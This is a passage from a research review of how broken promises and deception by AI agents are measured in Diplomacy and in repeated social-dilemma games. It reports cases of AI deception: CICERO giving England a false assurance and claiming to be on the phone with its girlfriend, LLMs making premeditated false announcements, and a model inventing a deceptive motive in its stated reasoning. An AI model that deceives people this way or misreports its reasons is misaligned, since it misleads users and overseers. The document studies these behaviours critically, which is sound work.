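This procedure counts mismatches between promises and moves, whatever their cause. Explaining why a player broke a promise requires other evidence, such as private plans. *When Agents Lie*, a study of language models in repeated games, recorded each model's private plan alongside its announcement and action.

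### What goes wrong at each step

"I'll support you into Holland" is plainly a commitment. "Sure" is one only if the previous message asked for something, and "Let's attack Germany" may be only a suggestion. If a researcher misses some commitments, the number of broken commitments per message will be too low, but the share of commitments broken will still be about right if players broke the missed ones about as often as the others.

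Some older Diplomacy agents negotiated in a formal notation, which made the second step unnecessary. *Agent Madoff* (2019) describes a framework in which a deal lists the orders players will give in particular phases and the provinces they will stay out of, called demilitarised zones. The framework didn't let agents break their deals, so there were no broken commitments to measure.

Players who write in English leave out what the board makes obvious. In an example from *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, England tells Germany that it can steal St Petersburg from Russia if it gets into Sweden, and adds, "I will support you there." Only the map shows that England is promising that its fleet in Norway will support a German fleet moving from the Skagerrak to Sweden.

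A speaker can also use the wrong word for an action. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), language models played a repeated game in which option A was defection and option B was cooperation. In one trial, Claude described both players choosing A as cooperation. If a model promises to cooperate but means A, a researcher who takes the word literally will check for B instead.

Conditions and withdrawals cause trouble in the third step. For example, England's promise of support may lapse if the French army stays in Belgium. France can also release England from the promise, but Germany can't do so on France's behalf. Language models often get releases wrong. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested them in scripted workplace chats and found that smaller models kept promises after the person they had promised released them, while larger ones dropped promises when anyone directly told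 them they could. England might also announce before the deadline that its fleet has to go to Norway. France then loses the support but can still change its orders, so this case arguably belongs in its own category.

The result of comparing promises with orders depends on how many turns the researcher checks. A promise not to attack "this year" covers both the spring and fall moves, so checking only the spring orders would miss an attack in the fall. The result also depends on whether the researcher uses the orders a player submitted or what happened on the board, where an invalid order looks like a decision to hold.

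The last step can change the result the most. Suppose England makes four promises in one turn.

| England's promise | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| To France: support the army's move from Belgium to Holland | F Nth S A Bel–Hol | Kept |
| To France: stay out of Brest | F Eng H | Kept |
| To Russia: stay out of Norway | F Nwg–Nwy | Broken |
| To Germany: hold the army in London if the German fleet leaves Denmark | The German fleet stays, and England orders A Lon–Wal | Condition unmet |

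England broke one promise. That is 1/4 of the promises it made, or 1/3 of the promises that applied. A program that ignores conditions would also count the promise to Germany as broken and report 2/4. If England sent 20 messages that turn, the rate per message would be 1/20.

### From English to a formal meaning

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues followed most of this procedure in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and CICERO playing the remaining powers. Unlike the players in CICERO's original league games, these people knew they were facing an AI. The games usually lasted 14 movement turns, with ten minutes of negotiation per turn.

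To extract commitments, the team used abstract meaning representation (AMR), which turns a sentence into a graph of concepts and the roles that connect them. The graph of "I'm moving to Brest" contains a move, a mover and a destination, but not the unit's starting location, because the sentence doesn't give it. The team added concepts that Diplomacy players need, including one for betrayal that covers words such as "stab".

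Annotators then wrote graphs for 8,878 utterances from the games Peskov had collected. They could see who was writing to whom, the season, and the positions on the board.

| Content of the utterance | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No intended move, such as "Lemme think about your idea" | 4,412 | 50% |
| Unit type, location or nationality missing | 3,306 | 37% |
| Agreement that doesn't say to what | 562 | 6% |
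| Full information | 598 | 7% |

So even when players discussed the game, they spelled out everything only about one time in seven.

The team used these graphs to train a parser, a language model that converts English into AMR, and tested it on games not used in training. They scored it with SMATCH, which measures the overlap between the parser's graph and the annotator's on a scale from 0 to 100. A parser trained on general English scored 22.8. Training it on the Diplomacy graphs raised this to 61.9, partly because it learned to leave out material irrelevant to the game. Giving the parser each message's sender and recipient, replacing pronouns with country names and writing out abbreviated provinces raised the score to 66.6.

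A graph with the right unit and action but the wrong province would earn most of the credit and still produce the wrong order, so this score doesn't mean that the parser got two-thirds of the orders right.

#### How often CICERO and people broke commitments

Wongkamjan and colleagues count a commitment as broken if the action in the message is missing from the sender's final orders:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a, A) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \notin A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

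Here *a* is the action that one player told another it would take, and *A* is the set of orders the first player submitted. Agreeing to another player's proposal counts as a commitment to carry it out.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Rate per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |
| Human to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| CICERO to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
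| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |

People broke commitments about twice as often per message as CICERO, but CICERO wrote nearly twice as many messages per game. Each human averaged 1.4 detected broken commitments per game and each CICERO averaged 1.3, which is almost no difference. To tell which side was more reliable, we would need to know how many commitments each made, and the team doesn't report that. If CICERO's extra messages were mostly small talk, CICERO was no more reliable than the people it played.

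#### How good the detector is

To check the detector, the team compared its output with experts' judgements of 4,792 messages.

| | Detector: broken | Detector: not broken |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: deceptive | 20 | 8 |
| Expert: not deceptive | 19 | 4,745 |

The detector found 20 of the 28 messages that the experts had marked, a recall of 71%. Twenty of its 39 alarms were correct, a precision of 51%. It flagged 0.4% of the messages the experts considered sound, but as with CICERO's intent-correspondence filter, sound messages were so common that these false alarms made up about half the total. The experts were also marking messages they saw as lies, which aren't quite the same as broken commitments.

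Several of the errors come from steps the formula leaves out. In one game, Turkey offered Italy a deal if Italy retreated from Serbia to Budapest. Italy answered, "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged." The parser dropped the condition and misread the reply as a promise to move to Serbia, which was an invalid order. When the move didn't happen, the detector marked Italy as deceptive. The parser also sometimes invented moves for short answers such as "Sure."

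The detector misses promises that aren't about a particular move. Italy once agreed to an alliance with Turkey that it didn't intend to honour, and no single order could contradict this agreement. The detector also misses agreements that players build up over many messages, because it looks back only to the previous message. In one long exchange, Germany and France agreed to demilitarise their border, and the detector didn't flag Germany's later move into the Ruhr.

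### Two GPT-4o judges

Duffy and colleagues did the same job with two instances of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, instead of annotators or a parser. The two instances read the messages and orders of four language models, each of which played France in eight games.

The first judge decides whether each message contains a promise, gives its confidence from 0 to 1 and assigns one of four types:

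- defence, such as a non-aggression pact
- neutrality, or staying out of a conflict
- offence, such as a joint attack
- support for another player's unit

When there are several possible promises, Duffy and colleagues keep only the one with the highest confidence. The second judge compares that promise with the model's next set of orders and marks it kept or broken. Attacking the recipient, helping someone else attack them, and failing to give promised help all count as breaking a promise.

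In the next table, the first figure in each cell is the share of promises of this type that the model broke. The figure in brackets is the share of all the model's promises that were of this type.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.9% (14.7%) | 10.4% (41.8%) | 59.8% (25.2%) | 65.8% (18.3%) |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% (7.9%) | 25.3% (48.8%) | 62.3% (25.6%) | 74.4% (17.7%) |
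| Mistral-Small | 28.7% (27.8%) | 23.2% (31.9%) | 78.1% (5.4%) | 76.0% (35.0%) |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% (13.3%) | 29.9% (30.4%) | 61.6% (47.9%) | 71.8% (8.4%) |

Every model broke most of its promises of offence and support. Across all types of promise, Gemini-2.5-Flash had the lowest average rate of broken promises, 35.2%, and Kimi-K2 the highest, 51.2%. Weighting the table's figures gives rates of about 44% for Qwen3 and 46% for Mistral-Small.

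Kimi-K2 broke the largest share of its promises partly because nearly half of them were for joint attacks, which all the models tended to break. If each model had made the same mix of promises as Gemini-2.5-Flash, the rates in the table imply that Kimi-K2 would have broken 48.4% of its promises, Mistral-Small 47.5% and Qwen3 44.9%. Gemini-2.5-Flash would still have a much lower rate, at 34.2%, but the other three would have similar rates.

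Duffy and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and its rate of broken commitments. They describe Gemini-2.5-Flash as larger than Kimi-K2 but list both as medium-sized elsewhere in the paper. With four models, only a very strong link would show up.

They suggest that the models have an emergent understanding of strategic cost, making promises they can easily keep and breaking the ones that would limit them most. But the pattern could also arise because some promises are easier to keep by chance. England's fleet in the North Sea, for example, can hold, support other units, or move to any of eleven neighbouring provinces. A promise to stay out of Belgium rules out one move, while a promise to support the French army into Holland rules out every order but one. A model that forgot all its promises would therefore still keep most of those about neutrality and break most of those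 about support.

#### Checks on the judges

Duffy and colleagues checked the judging on 50 messages with three instances of GPT-4o, each with a different randomness setting. The three agreed 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.5. With 84% agreement, a kappa of 0.5 means that about 68% agreement would be expected by chance.

Agreement among the three GPT-4o judges shows only that the model is moderately consistent with itself, since copies of a model can make the same mistake. Duffy and colleagues treat the agreement as validation, but they don't report a comparison with human labels, which would be needed to know how often the judges are right.

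The prompts may lead the judges to make mistakes. The first judge's instructions list "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit agreements, so a proposal that the recipient turned down could count as a promise. The second judge can only mark a promise as kept or broken, even though the first has already labelled some promises as conditional. Its prompt includes the promises and the subsequent actions, but not later messages in which the players may have dropped the plan. These problems probably affect promises of offence and support most, because those usually depend on what the other player does.

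Checking only the next set of orders can miss commitments that are broken later. In one game, Kimi-K2 made a deal with Italy in the fall of 1906. Italy complied in full, but Kimi-K2 invaded in the spring of 1908. The tracker would count the invasion only if Kimi-K2 had made a new promise shortly before it.

Duffy and colleagues don't say how many promises they tracked. If the table pools all eight games, the 78.1% for Mistral-Small's offence promises must come from at least 32 promises. These are 5.4% of the total, so the total would be nearly 600 or more. But promises within a game aren't independent. If France decides to turn on Germany, it may break a dozen promises for the same reason. Eight games is therefore a small sample for comparing models, even with hundreds of promises, and Duffy and colleagues call their analysis of the overall rates preliminary.

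All four models date from 2025. No one appears to have published a similar count for models released in 2026, although researchers have had such models play Diplomacy. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), for example, reports that GPT-5.4, playing Austria, scored seven supply centres in its best game and four in a typical one.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

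Researchers who know a judge's accuracy can remove its errors from the average. Suppose a model makes 800 promises and breaks 100 of them, a true rate of 12.5%. A judge that is right 90% of the time on both kept and broken promises will catch 90 of the 100 broken ones, but it will also wrongly mark 70 of the 700 kept ones as broken. It will therefore report 160 broken promises, or 20%.

The errors don't cancel out, because there are seven times as many kept promises to get wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

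$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For broken promises, *p̂* is the rate the judge reports, *q*<sub>1</sub> is the share of broken promises it marks as broken, and *q*<sub>0</sub> is the share of kept promises it marks as kept. With the numbers above, the formula recovers the true rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{0.20 + 0.90 - 1}{0.90 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.10}{0.80} = 0.125$$

A judge that errs equally often on kept and broken promises pulls every measured rate of breaking them towards 50%. If we assume, for illustration, that the GPT-4o judges were right 90% of the time, the true rate would be 0.5% rather than 10.4% for Gemini-2.5-Flash's neutrality promises, and 80.5% rather than 74.4% for Qwen3's promises of support. The contrast between types of promise would then be sharper than in the table.

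Measuring the judge's accuracy requires a calibration set, a sample of promises that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee and colleagues give an example in which the judge reports 30% and is right on 90% of one class and 70% of the other. Getting a 95% confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 labelled examples, no matter how many the judge has labelled alone.

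#### When one correction doesn't fit both sides

The experts' labels in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* can serve as a calibration set, which gives a *q*<sub>1</sub> of 71% and a *q*<sub>0</sub> of 99.6%. Across all recipients, the detector flagged 1.3% of the messages from people and 0.64% of those from CICERO. After correction with the formula, the human rate is still 1.3%, but CICERO's falls to 0.34%. People therefore seem to break commitments almost four times as often per message as CICERO, rather than twice as often.

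That result assumes the detector makes the same errors on messages from people and from CICERO, which is doubtful. People and CICERO write differently, and the parser has trouble with complicated sentences and one-word replies. If the expert sample contained human and CICERO messages in the same proportion as the games did, false-alarm rates of 0.9% on human messages and 0.2% on CICERO's would fit the overall figure of 0.4%. With those rates, the whole difference between people and CICERO would disappear. Wongkamjan and colleagues report only combined errors for the two, so the data can't rule this out.

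Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly a shared correction can mislead. He measures a judge's quality by *J* = *q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Because the formula divides by *J*, any mismatch between the models grows as the judge gets worse. When Fiedler had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions, *J* was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. In one of his comparisons, a shared correction confidently favoured the less accurate model.

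A comparison of Gemini-2.5-Flash and Kimi-K2 could go wrong in the same way if GPT-4o interprets one model's promises more accurately than the other's. Kimi-K2 threatens and bargains more, so it may make more conditional offers. Checking for this difference in accuracy would require a labelled sample from each model.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

CICERO's 0.8% and Kimi-K2's 51.2% can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of all messages and the second is a share of selected promises. Suppose a player makes 40 promises in 1,000 messages and breaks 14 of the promises. Its rate is 1.4% by the first method, about the same as the human players', and 35% by the second, about the same as Gemini-2.5-Flash's.

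Studies of other games calculate their rates out of still other totals. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) had frontier models publicly announce their actions in one-shot games and then choose what to do. The models broke their word in 56.6% of scenarios on average, but the study had specifically searched for scenarios that gave them an opportunity to break a promise. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents in a game about sustainability said they would do next turn with what they did. It classed 44% of the statements as dishonest when the agents had no permission to lie and 65% when they had permission.

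| Study | What counts as broken | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *More Victories, Less Cooperation* | A move in a message is missing from the final orders | All messages | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| Duffy and colleagues | GPT-4o judges that the next orders break a promise | Promises the first judge selected | 35.2% to 51.2% |
| *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* | The action differs from the announcement | Game scenarios | 56.6% |
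| *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* | The action differs from the stated intention | Statements of intention | 44% to 65% |

The definitions also differ, so using the same denominator wouldn't be enough to make the rates comparable. In the sustainability game, most of the dishonest statements were bluffs or diversions. Backstabbing, where an agent broke a stated peaceful commitment, made up only about 0.4% to 2% of statements. A reader could quote either the rate of all dishonest statements or the rate of backstabbing as that study's rate of broken promises.

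CICERO also faced different opponents from the models in Duffy and colleagues' games. It played against people and other copies of itself, while they mostly played against small language models. An agent with weak neighbours has more chances to profit from an attack, so it may break more promises than it would against strong ones. A player that promises only what it would have done anyway will have an excellent record of keeping its promises against any opponent.

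To compare CICERO with a prompted agent, a researcher would have to put both in the same positions against the same opponents, run the same detector over all the messages, and have people label a sample of each agent's messages. The researcher should report the number of promises found, set aside, kept and broken, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

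## Telling deception from error and change of plan

If England promises to support the French army into Holland but doesn't, it may have lied, changed its mind, forgotten the promise or written the wrong order. Counting broken commitments doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Telling them apart requires a clear definition of each and a record of what England was planning when it made the promise.

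### What counts as a lie

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Mahon, 2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of lying, under which a person lies by telling someone something they believe to be false, intending the other person to believe it. A lie is still a lie if the other person doesn't believe it, but deception requires the deceiver to intentionally cause a false belief, knowing or believing that it is false. A player can also deceive without saying anything, for example by moving a fleet as if to attack somewhere else.

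A sender who makes a promise claims to intend to keep it. If England promises France support while planning to take Belgium instead, it is lying about its intentions, even if it later gives the support. If England meant the promise when it wrote but then sent its fleet to Norway, it broke the promise without having lied, although France may reasonably object that England didn't warn it.

Accidental deception means unintentionally giving someone a false belief about one's actions. England might name the wrong province in its message, or describe a plan that changed while it was writing. Although France's attack still fails, this isn't deception by Mahon's definition, because England didn't intend to mislead.

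Some philosophers hold that a statement is a lie only if the speaker vouches for its truth. Much bluffing in games would then not be lying, since poker players, for example, don't vouch for what they say about their hands. Diplomacy is a harder case because the rules allow players to say anything, but players ask for one another's word, rely on it and complain when someone breaks it.

Applying this to software requires a way to tell what a program believes and intends. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) defines both through behaviour. Roughly, an agent believes something if it acts as it would after observing it to be true. It intends an effect if it acts partly to bring that effect about, so it might act differently if the effect were guaranteed anyway. Suppose England promises support, perhaps to draw the French army out of Belgium. A researcher could test for that intention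 by rerunning the position with a French army that is certain to leave whatever England writes. If England no longer makes the promise, it was probably making it to move the army.

### Two questions about every promise

Promises fall into four groups, depending on whether they matched the sender's plan when the sender wrote them and whether they matched the sender's move at the deadline.

| | Orders match the message | Orders contradict the message |
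|---|---|---|
| Message matched the plan | England plans to support France into Holland, promises to and does. | England plans the support and promises it, then sends the fleet to Norway after news about Russia. |
| Message contradicted the plan | England plans to take Belgium but promises support. Germany then threatens the English coast, and England gives the support to keep France friendly. | England plans to take Belgium, promises support and takes Belgium. |

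France can see whether England kept its promise, but not what England had planned. If France punishes every broken promise as a lie and trusts every player who keeps a promise, it will sometimes punish a sincere ally and sometimes trust a player who had meant to attack.

The table doesn't show whether the sender meant to mislead. The bottom row includes messages that contradict the plan because of a wording mistake, such as CICERO's confused request to Italy about Venice. The right-hand column includes orders written by mistake, such as England's order to support Belgium in place. The two answers narrow down the cause, but a researcher still has to rule out mistakes before calling anything in the bottom row a lie.

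### Was CICERO honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled CICERO to be "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke to. They argued that CICERO wrote its messages from its real plan, so a broken promise meant that it had later changed that plan, not that it had lied.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *AI Deception*, a survey of systems that mislead people. Their main example from transcripts of CICERO's games is what they call premeditated deception. CICERO, playing France, arranged with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved there. Once England seemed reassured, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because CICERO made its offer to England after planning the attack with Germany.

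The sequence is awkward for CICERO's defenders, but it doesn't quite establish a mismatch between message and plan. CICERO's agreement with Germany was also only a message. The planner started again after every message, so CICERO could in principle have dropped the attack, made a sincere offer to England and then returned to the attack. A simpler explanation, which seems more likely, is that the offer never came from the planner. "I'll defend you if anyone invades" depends on what a third player does, which an intent doesn't cover. The dialogue model could have added the offer because human players often make one in such conversations. CICERO also used separate machines for different conversations, and they could have been working from different plans.

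If the dialogue model alone produced the offer, calling it "premeditated" is inaccurate. But England still received a false assurance, and which component wrote it makes little difference to England.

In another of Park and colleagues' examples, CICERO, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, CICERO answered that it had expected Russia to make its gains in Turkey and then attack Austria. The planner passes orders to the dialogue model without the reasons for them, so this explanation is what an Austrian player might plausibly write, not a report of the calculation that led to the attack.

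In a third example, CICERO made a plainly false statement that had nothing to do with orders. After it had been offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The reply helped to hide that the player was talking to a machine. It also shows how easily a model trained on human messages produces falsehoods that are not part of any plan.

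In a statement that AFP quoted in 2024, Meta said CICERO was purely a research project and its models were trained only to play Diplomacy. That addresses the worry that Meta might use the technology in products, but it doesn't explain what happened in the North Sea.

#### What the planner's logs could settle

A transcript contains only messages and orders. To place the North Sea offer in the right row of the table, a researcher would need the following, with times:

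- the intent that the dialogue model received for the message to England
- the planner's latest action for CICERO at that moment, in case the message came from an older plan
- the same two records for the messages to Germany on either side of it
- the other candidate messages to England, with the filters' verdicts on each

If the intent for England already contained orders for the attack, the offer contradicted the plan when CICERO sent it. If the intent contained defensive orders, CICERO changed its plan twice. An intent consistent with both explanations would suggest that the offer came from the dialogue model.

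These records would be better evidence than any language model's account of its own plans, because CICERO's planner really does choose its orders.

#### Silence about an attack

The logs wouldn't settle the separate complaint that CICERO misled people by leaving things out. For example, its message to Russia before the planned move in the Barents Sea belongs in the top row of the table, even though the message didn't mention the attack.

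Philosophers disagree on whether such silence is deception. Under the definition Mahon sets out, a deceiver must cause a false belief. Chisholm and Feehan (1977), in *The Intent to Deceive*, also count letting someone keep a false belief. Their definition seems too broad for Diplomacy if it makes every secret a deception, because players have no duty to warn an enemy of an attack.

The reason for the silence matters, though. A player may say nothing about Belgium because the subject never comes up, but CICERO's value filter could discard an honest warning because of how the recipient was likely to respond. The omission looks intentional by Ward and colleagues' test, since CICERO would have had no reason to drop the warning if the recipient's orders were certain to stay the same.

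"Largely honest" is therefore a fair description of what CICERO wrote about its own current orders, apart from errors, but a poor guide to what its partners could safely conclude from a friendly conversation.

### Writing down the plan before the promise

Prompted agents have no planner whose logs a researcher could read, but they can write a plan down. *When Agents Lie* uses this in six simple games, each with five agents playing ten rounds. In every round:

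1. Each agent privately writes the action it intends to take, what it will announce and how it will react to the others.
2. The agents announce their actions one after another, and each sees the announcements before its own.
3. Each agent reads all the announcements and privately chooses its action.

The researchers repeated this 20 times for each game with groups made up entirely of GPT-5.2, Claude-Opus-4.6 or Llama-4-Maverick. This produced 1,000 announcements per model in each game, and each announcement falls under one of the table's four outcomes.

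In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish costs \$6 more than the cheap one and is worth \$5 more to the person who eats it, but that person pays only a fifth of the extra cost. Each diner does better by ordering the expensive dish, although all five would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, volunteers get nothing and everyone else gets \$1, but everyone loses \$5 if nobody volunteers. In the El Farol game, a bar is worth visiting only if fewer than half the agents go.

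| Model and game | Matched the plan, kept | Contradicted the plan, kept | Matched the plan, broken | Contradicted the plan, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Diner's Dilemma | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma | 52.4% | 18.4% | 27.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude-Opus-4.6, El Farol | 41.4% | 22.0% | 9.6% | 27.0% |
| Claude-Opus-4.6, Weakest Link | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
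| Llama-4-Maverick, El Farol | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.6% |

In Weakest Link, the last game listed for Claude-Opus-4.6, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so agents gain little by misleading one another.

The study measures how many broken announcements an agent had already planned to break:

$$\text{premeditation rate} = \frac{\text{broken announcements that contradicted the plan when made}}{\text{all broken announcements}}$$

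The share of broken announcements that had contradicted the plan exceeds 90% in the conditions with the most broken announcements. Over all 18 combinations of model and game, it is about 79%, calculated from the published shares. In 13 of the 17 combinations with any broken announcements, most of them had contradicted the plan.

The paper reports that a single model broke anywhere from 0% to 98.6% of its announcements, but in its tables those two figures belong to different models. Claude-Opus-4.6 ranged from 0% to 61.9%, GPT-5.2 from 15.3% to 96.7%, and Llama-4-Maverick from about 10% to 98.6%. These ranges are still very wide, so a model's record in one game is a poor predictor of its behavior in another.

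A broken promise alone is weak evidence of a lie, as the two GPT-5.2 rows show. Of the announcements it broke, GPT-5.2 had planned to break nearly all in the Diner's Dilemma but fewer than one in twenty in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

#### Changes of mind and lies that fool nobody

The study calls an agent "impulsive" when it announces the move it plans to make and then makes a different one. That label may be unfair in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where an agent that plans to volunteer and says so can earn \$1 by backing out after hearing someone else offer. Backing out for this reason is a considered response to new information, but it looks the same in the data as acting on a whim.

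In El Farol, 22% of Claude-Opus-4.6's announcements were examples of the opposite case, contradicting its plan but matching what it finally did. These agents would look honest to everyone else, like the England that promised support in bad faith and then gave it.

A planned lie doesn't always deceive. After each round, the agents rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, where 1 meant that the other agent would definitely defect or lie. GPT-5.2 agents in the Diner's Dilemma gave an average rating of 1.17. They kept announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, but by their own ratings they had mostly stopped believing each other. In the same game, Llama-4-Maverick agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which left all of them better off than the GPT-5.2 group. The study classifies both patterns as premeditated deception, although few of the usual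 objections to lying apply to the second.

#### What the written plan can prove

The premeditation rate has a small problem in games with more than two actions. Suppose an agent plans to catch five fish from a shared lake, announces two and catches three. The formula counts this as premeditated, but according to the paper's text, an action that matches neither the plan nor the announcement shouldn't count. This discrepancy can't arise in the Diner's Dilemma or El Farol, where agents have only two options, so it doesn't affect the highest rates.

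The more serious doubt is about the plan itself. The researchers acknowledge that the model generates the plan as text, which may not reflect the computation behind its choice. Their prompts also encourage the model to follow it. In the planning prompt, they ask separately what the agent will do and what it will say, which suggests that the two might differ. They then show the model its plan again just before it announces and just before it acts, so an agent that planned to "announce cheap, order expensive" is likely to do it.

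Some of the 79% may therefore come from showing the model its plan. The researchers didn't run a version that hid the plan before the final choice, which would show how often the model arrives at the same action without the reminder.

### Breaking promises that someone else made

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, a companion study of nine models in the same six games, removes the sender's plan. The researchers assign each model an announcement and tell it in the prompt that it has publicly announced that action. They then list the other players' announcements and ask the model for an action. Every model therefore has the same promises to keep or break. Because the models did not choose these promises, none can have been insincere, so the broken ones fall in the right-hand column but in no row.

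The study sorts broken promises by who gains if everyone else acts as announced. For each type, the researchers counted how often the models broke a promise in that way when they had the chance.

| Type | Effect on the sender | Effect on the group | Share of opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | Does no harm | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Harms it | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | No gain | Helps it | 27.7% |
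| Sabotaging | No gain | No help | 19.3% |

One of the study's examples shows why breaking a promise can be the right choice. Three fishers share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. The prompt tells the model that it has announced a catch of two, and the other fishers have each announced four. If all three keep their word, they catch ten fish and everyone gets nothing. If the model catches one fish instead of two, the total is nine and the lake survives for everyone. In Diplomacy, this is closer to England withdrawing support that would wreck a joint attack than to England betraying an ally.

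Random error is unlikely to explain most of the broken promises, because the table shows that the models broke their word much more readily when they gained from it. Some of the sabotaging cases are probably errors, such as miscalculating whether the lake would collapse. Others may be gambles that would have succeeded if another player had also changed course.

A model's strong preference for breaking its word when it gains by doing so isn't evidence that it intends to deceive. In the Public Goods game, players choose how many of five tokens to put in a shared pool, and each earns most by contributing none. A model that ignored its announcement and always contributed nothing would keep its word only when the assigned number was zero. With six possible numbers, evenly spread, it would break its word 83% of the time. In the Diner's Dilemma, a model that always ordered the expensive dish would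 break its word 50% of the time. Both GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini broke their word at almost exactly these rates, for every group size from three to five.

Those two models may therefore have chosen as though they had promised nothing, which would be a different cause of broken commitments from lying or a change of plan. The prompt gives them little reason to do otherwise, since it instructs them to maximise their outcome and doesn't mention any benefit from keeping their word.

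### Telling agents that they may lie

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* doesn't record plans either, but in some games the prompt adds that agents are allowed to lie, which should affect lies more than mistakes. Twenty agents, all running on GPT-5-mini, manage industry and armies and can attack their neighbours. Each may declare whom it will attack next turn, or that it will attack nobody. The researchers compared about 18,700 declarations with what the agents did on the following turn.

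Permission raised the share of false declarations from 44% to 65%. The rise suggests that at least some agents were choosing to mislead, because permission would probably have little effect on errors from forgetting or clumsy orders. It came mainly from diversions, in which an agent names one target and attacks another. These doubled from 17% to 34% of declarations. Bluffs, in which an agent announces an attack and then doesn't attack, rose only modestly.

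The 44% is harder to explain. An agent that sincerely announces an attack may find on the next turn that its target has built a larger army, or that a third agent has destroyed its own army. Calling off the attack would then be sensible, but the study would count it as a bluff. England's threat to take Norway would also count as a bluff if England called off the attack because Russia had moved a second unit there.

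The mix of types partly fits this explanation, since events can upset a plan to attack more easily than a plan to do nothing, and agents rarely promised peace before attacking. But the researchers would need a private plan for each declaration to tell how many of the bluffs were insincere when made. The 44% shouldn't be taken as a general rate of lying, because it comes from one model and from agents that depend on the prompt for all their information.

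### Does written reasoning give the real cause?

Asking the agent would be a convenient way to tell deception from error, and *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* did something close to this by collecting the reasoning that models gave with each answer. Another model, GPT-5.1, scored 20,428 of these texts from 1 to 5 for awareness that the agent was breaking its word. The researchers conclude that agents mostly break promises without expressing such awareness.

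Their detailed figures support this for the total but not for most of the models. Scores of 1 and 2, which mean that the reasoning doesn't acknowledge the break, make up 54% of all cases but more than half for only four of the nine models. The share is 89% for GPT-5-nano and 85% for GPT-5-mini, but 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21% for Qwen3-235B.

Several of the study's own examples suggest that the texts are unreliable evidence of cause:

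- Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained one broken promise by writing, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more". The researchers had assigned that announcement, so this can't have been the reason for it. The model supplied a deceptive motive for something it hadn't done.
- Qwen3-30B argued that catching more than the zero fish it had promised would violate its promise, and concluded that zero was the best choice. Its recorded action was five.
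- In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught fewer fish than announced because it wasn't sure the others had finished fishing. The judge gave this the highest score, for strategic awareness, though the reasoning describes caution.

The first example is the most damaging, because if a model can invent a scheme to explain an announcement it never made, a text that describes a scheme doesn't prove that there was one. The plans in *When Agents Lie* are better evidence, because the model writes them before it acts and they predict what it does. But they could be accurate because the model reads the plan and follows it, in which case the text helps cause the action without revealing any cause that existed before it was written.

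Written reasoning that doesn't mention deception doesn't prove that the model didn't intend to deceive, either. The prompts asked for only brief reasoning, and the researchers note that some companies filter their models' reasoning before releasing it. A model may also consider its promise without mentioning it.

Written reasoning is most useful as a source of hypotheses. If the agent playing England writes that it dropped its promise because Russia threatened Norway, a researcher can remove the threat from the prompt and see whether the agent keeps the promise.

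### A test for each cause

The tests below follow from the definitions and from the gaps in these experiments. Most require saving the exact prompts and rerunning the agent with one thing changed. Each version needs many runs because a language model's answers vary from run to run.

| Possible cause | Test | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Insincere promise | The plan contradicted the promise when the agent made it, and the agent stops making the promise if it can't affect the recipient's orders. | A plan saved before each message, and reruns with the recipient's orders fixed |
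| Sincere promise later dropped | The plan matched the promise and changed afterwards. Removing the news that arrived in between restores the promised order. | A plan saved after each message, and reruns without the news |
| Slip in a message | The message contradicts the plan, and similar slips are as common when they hurt the sender as when they help. | The plan behind each message, and a sample of contradictions sorted by who gained |
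| Message from a stale plan | The message matches an earlier plan but not the latest one. | The time of each plan, and the version behind each message |
| Forgotten promise | Putting the exact promise back into the order prompt makes the agent keep it. | The full order prompt, and reruns with the promise added |
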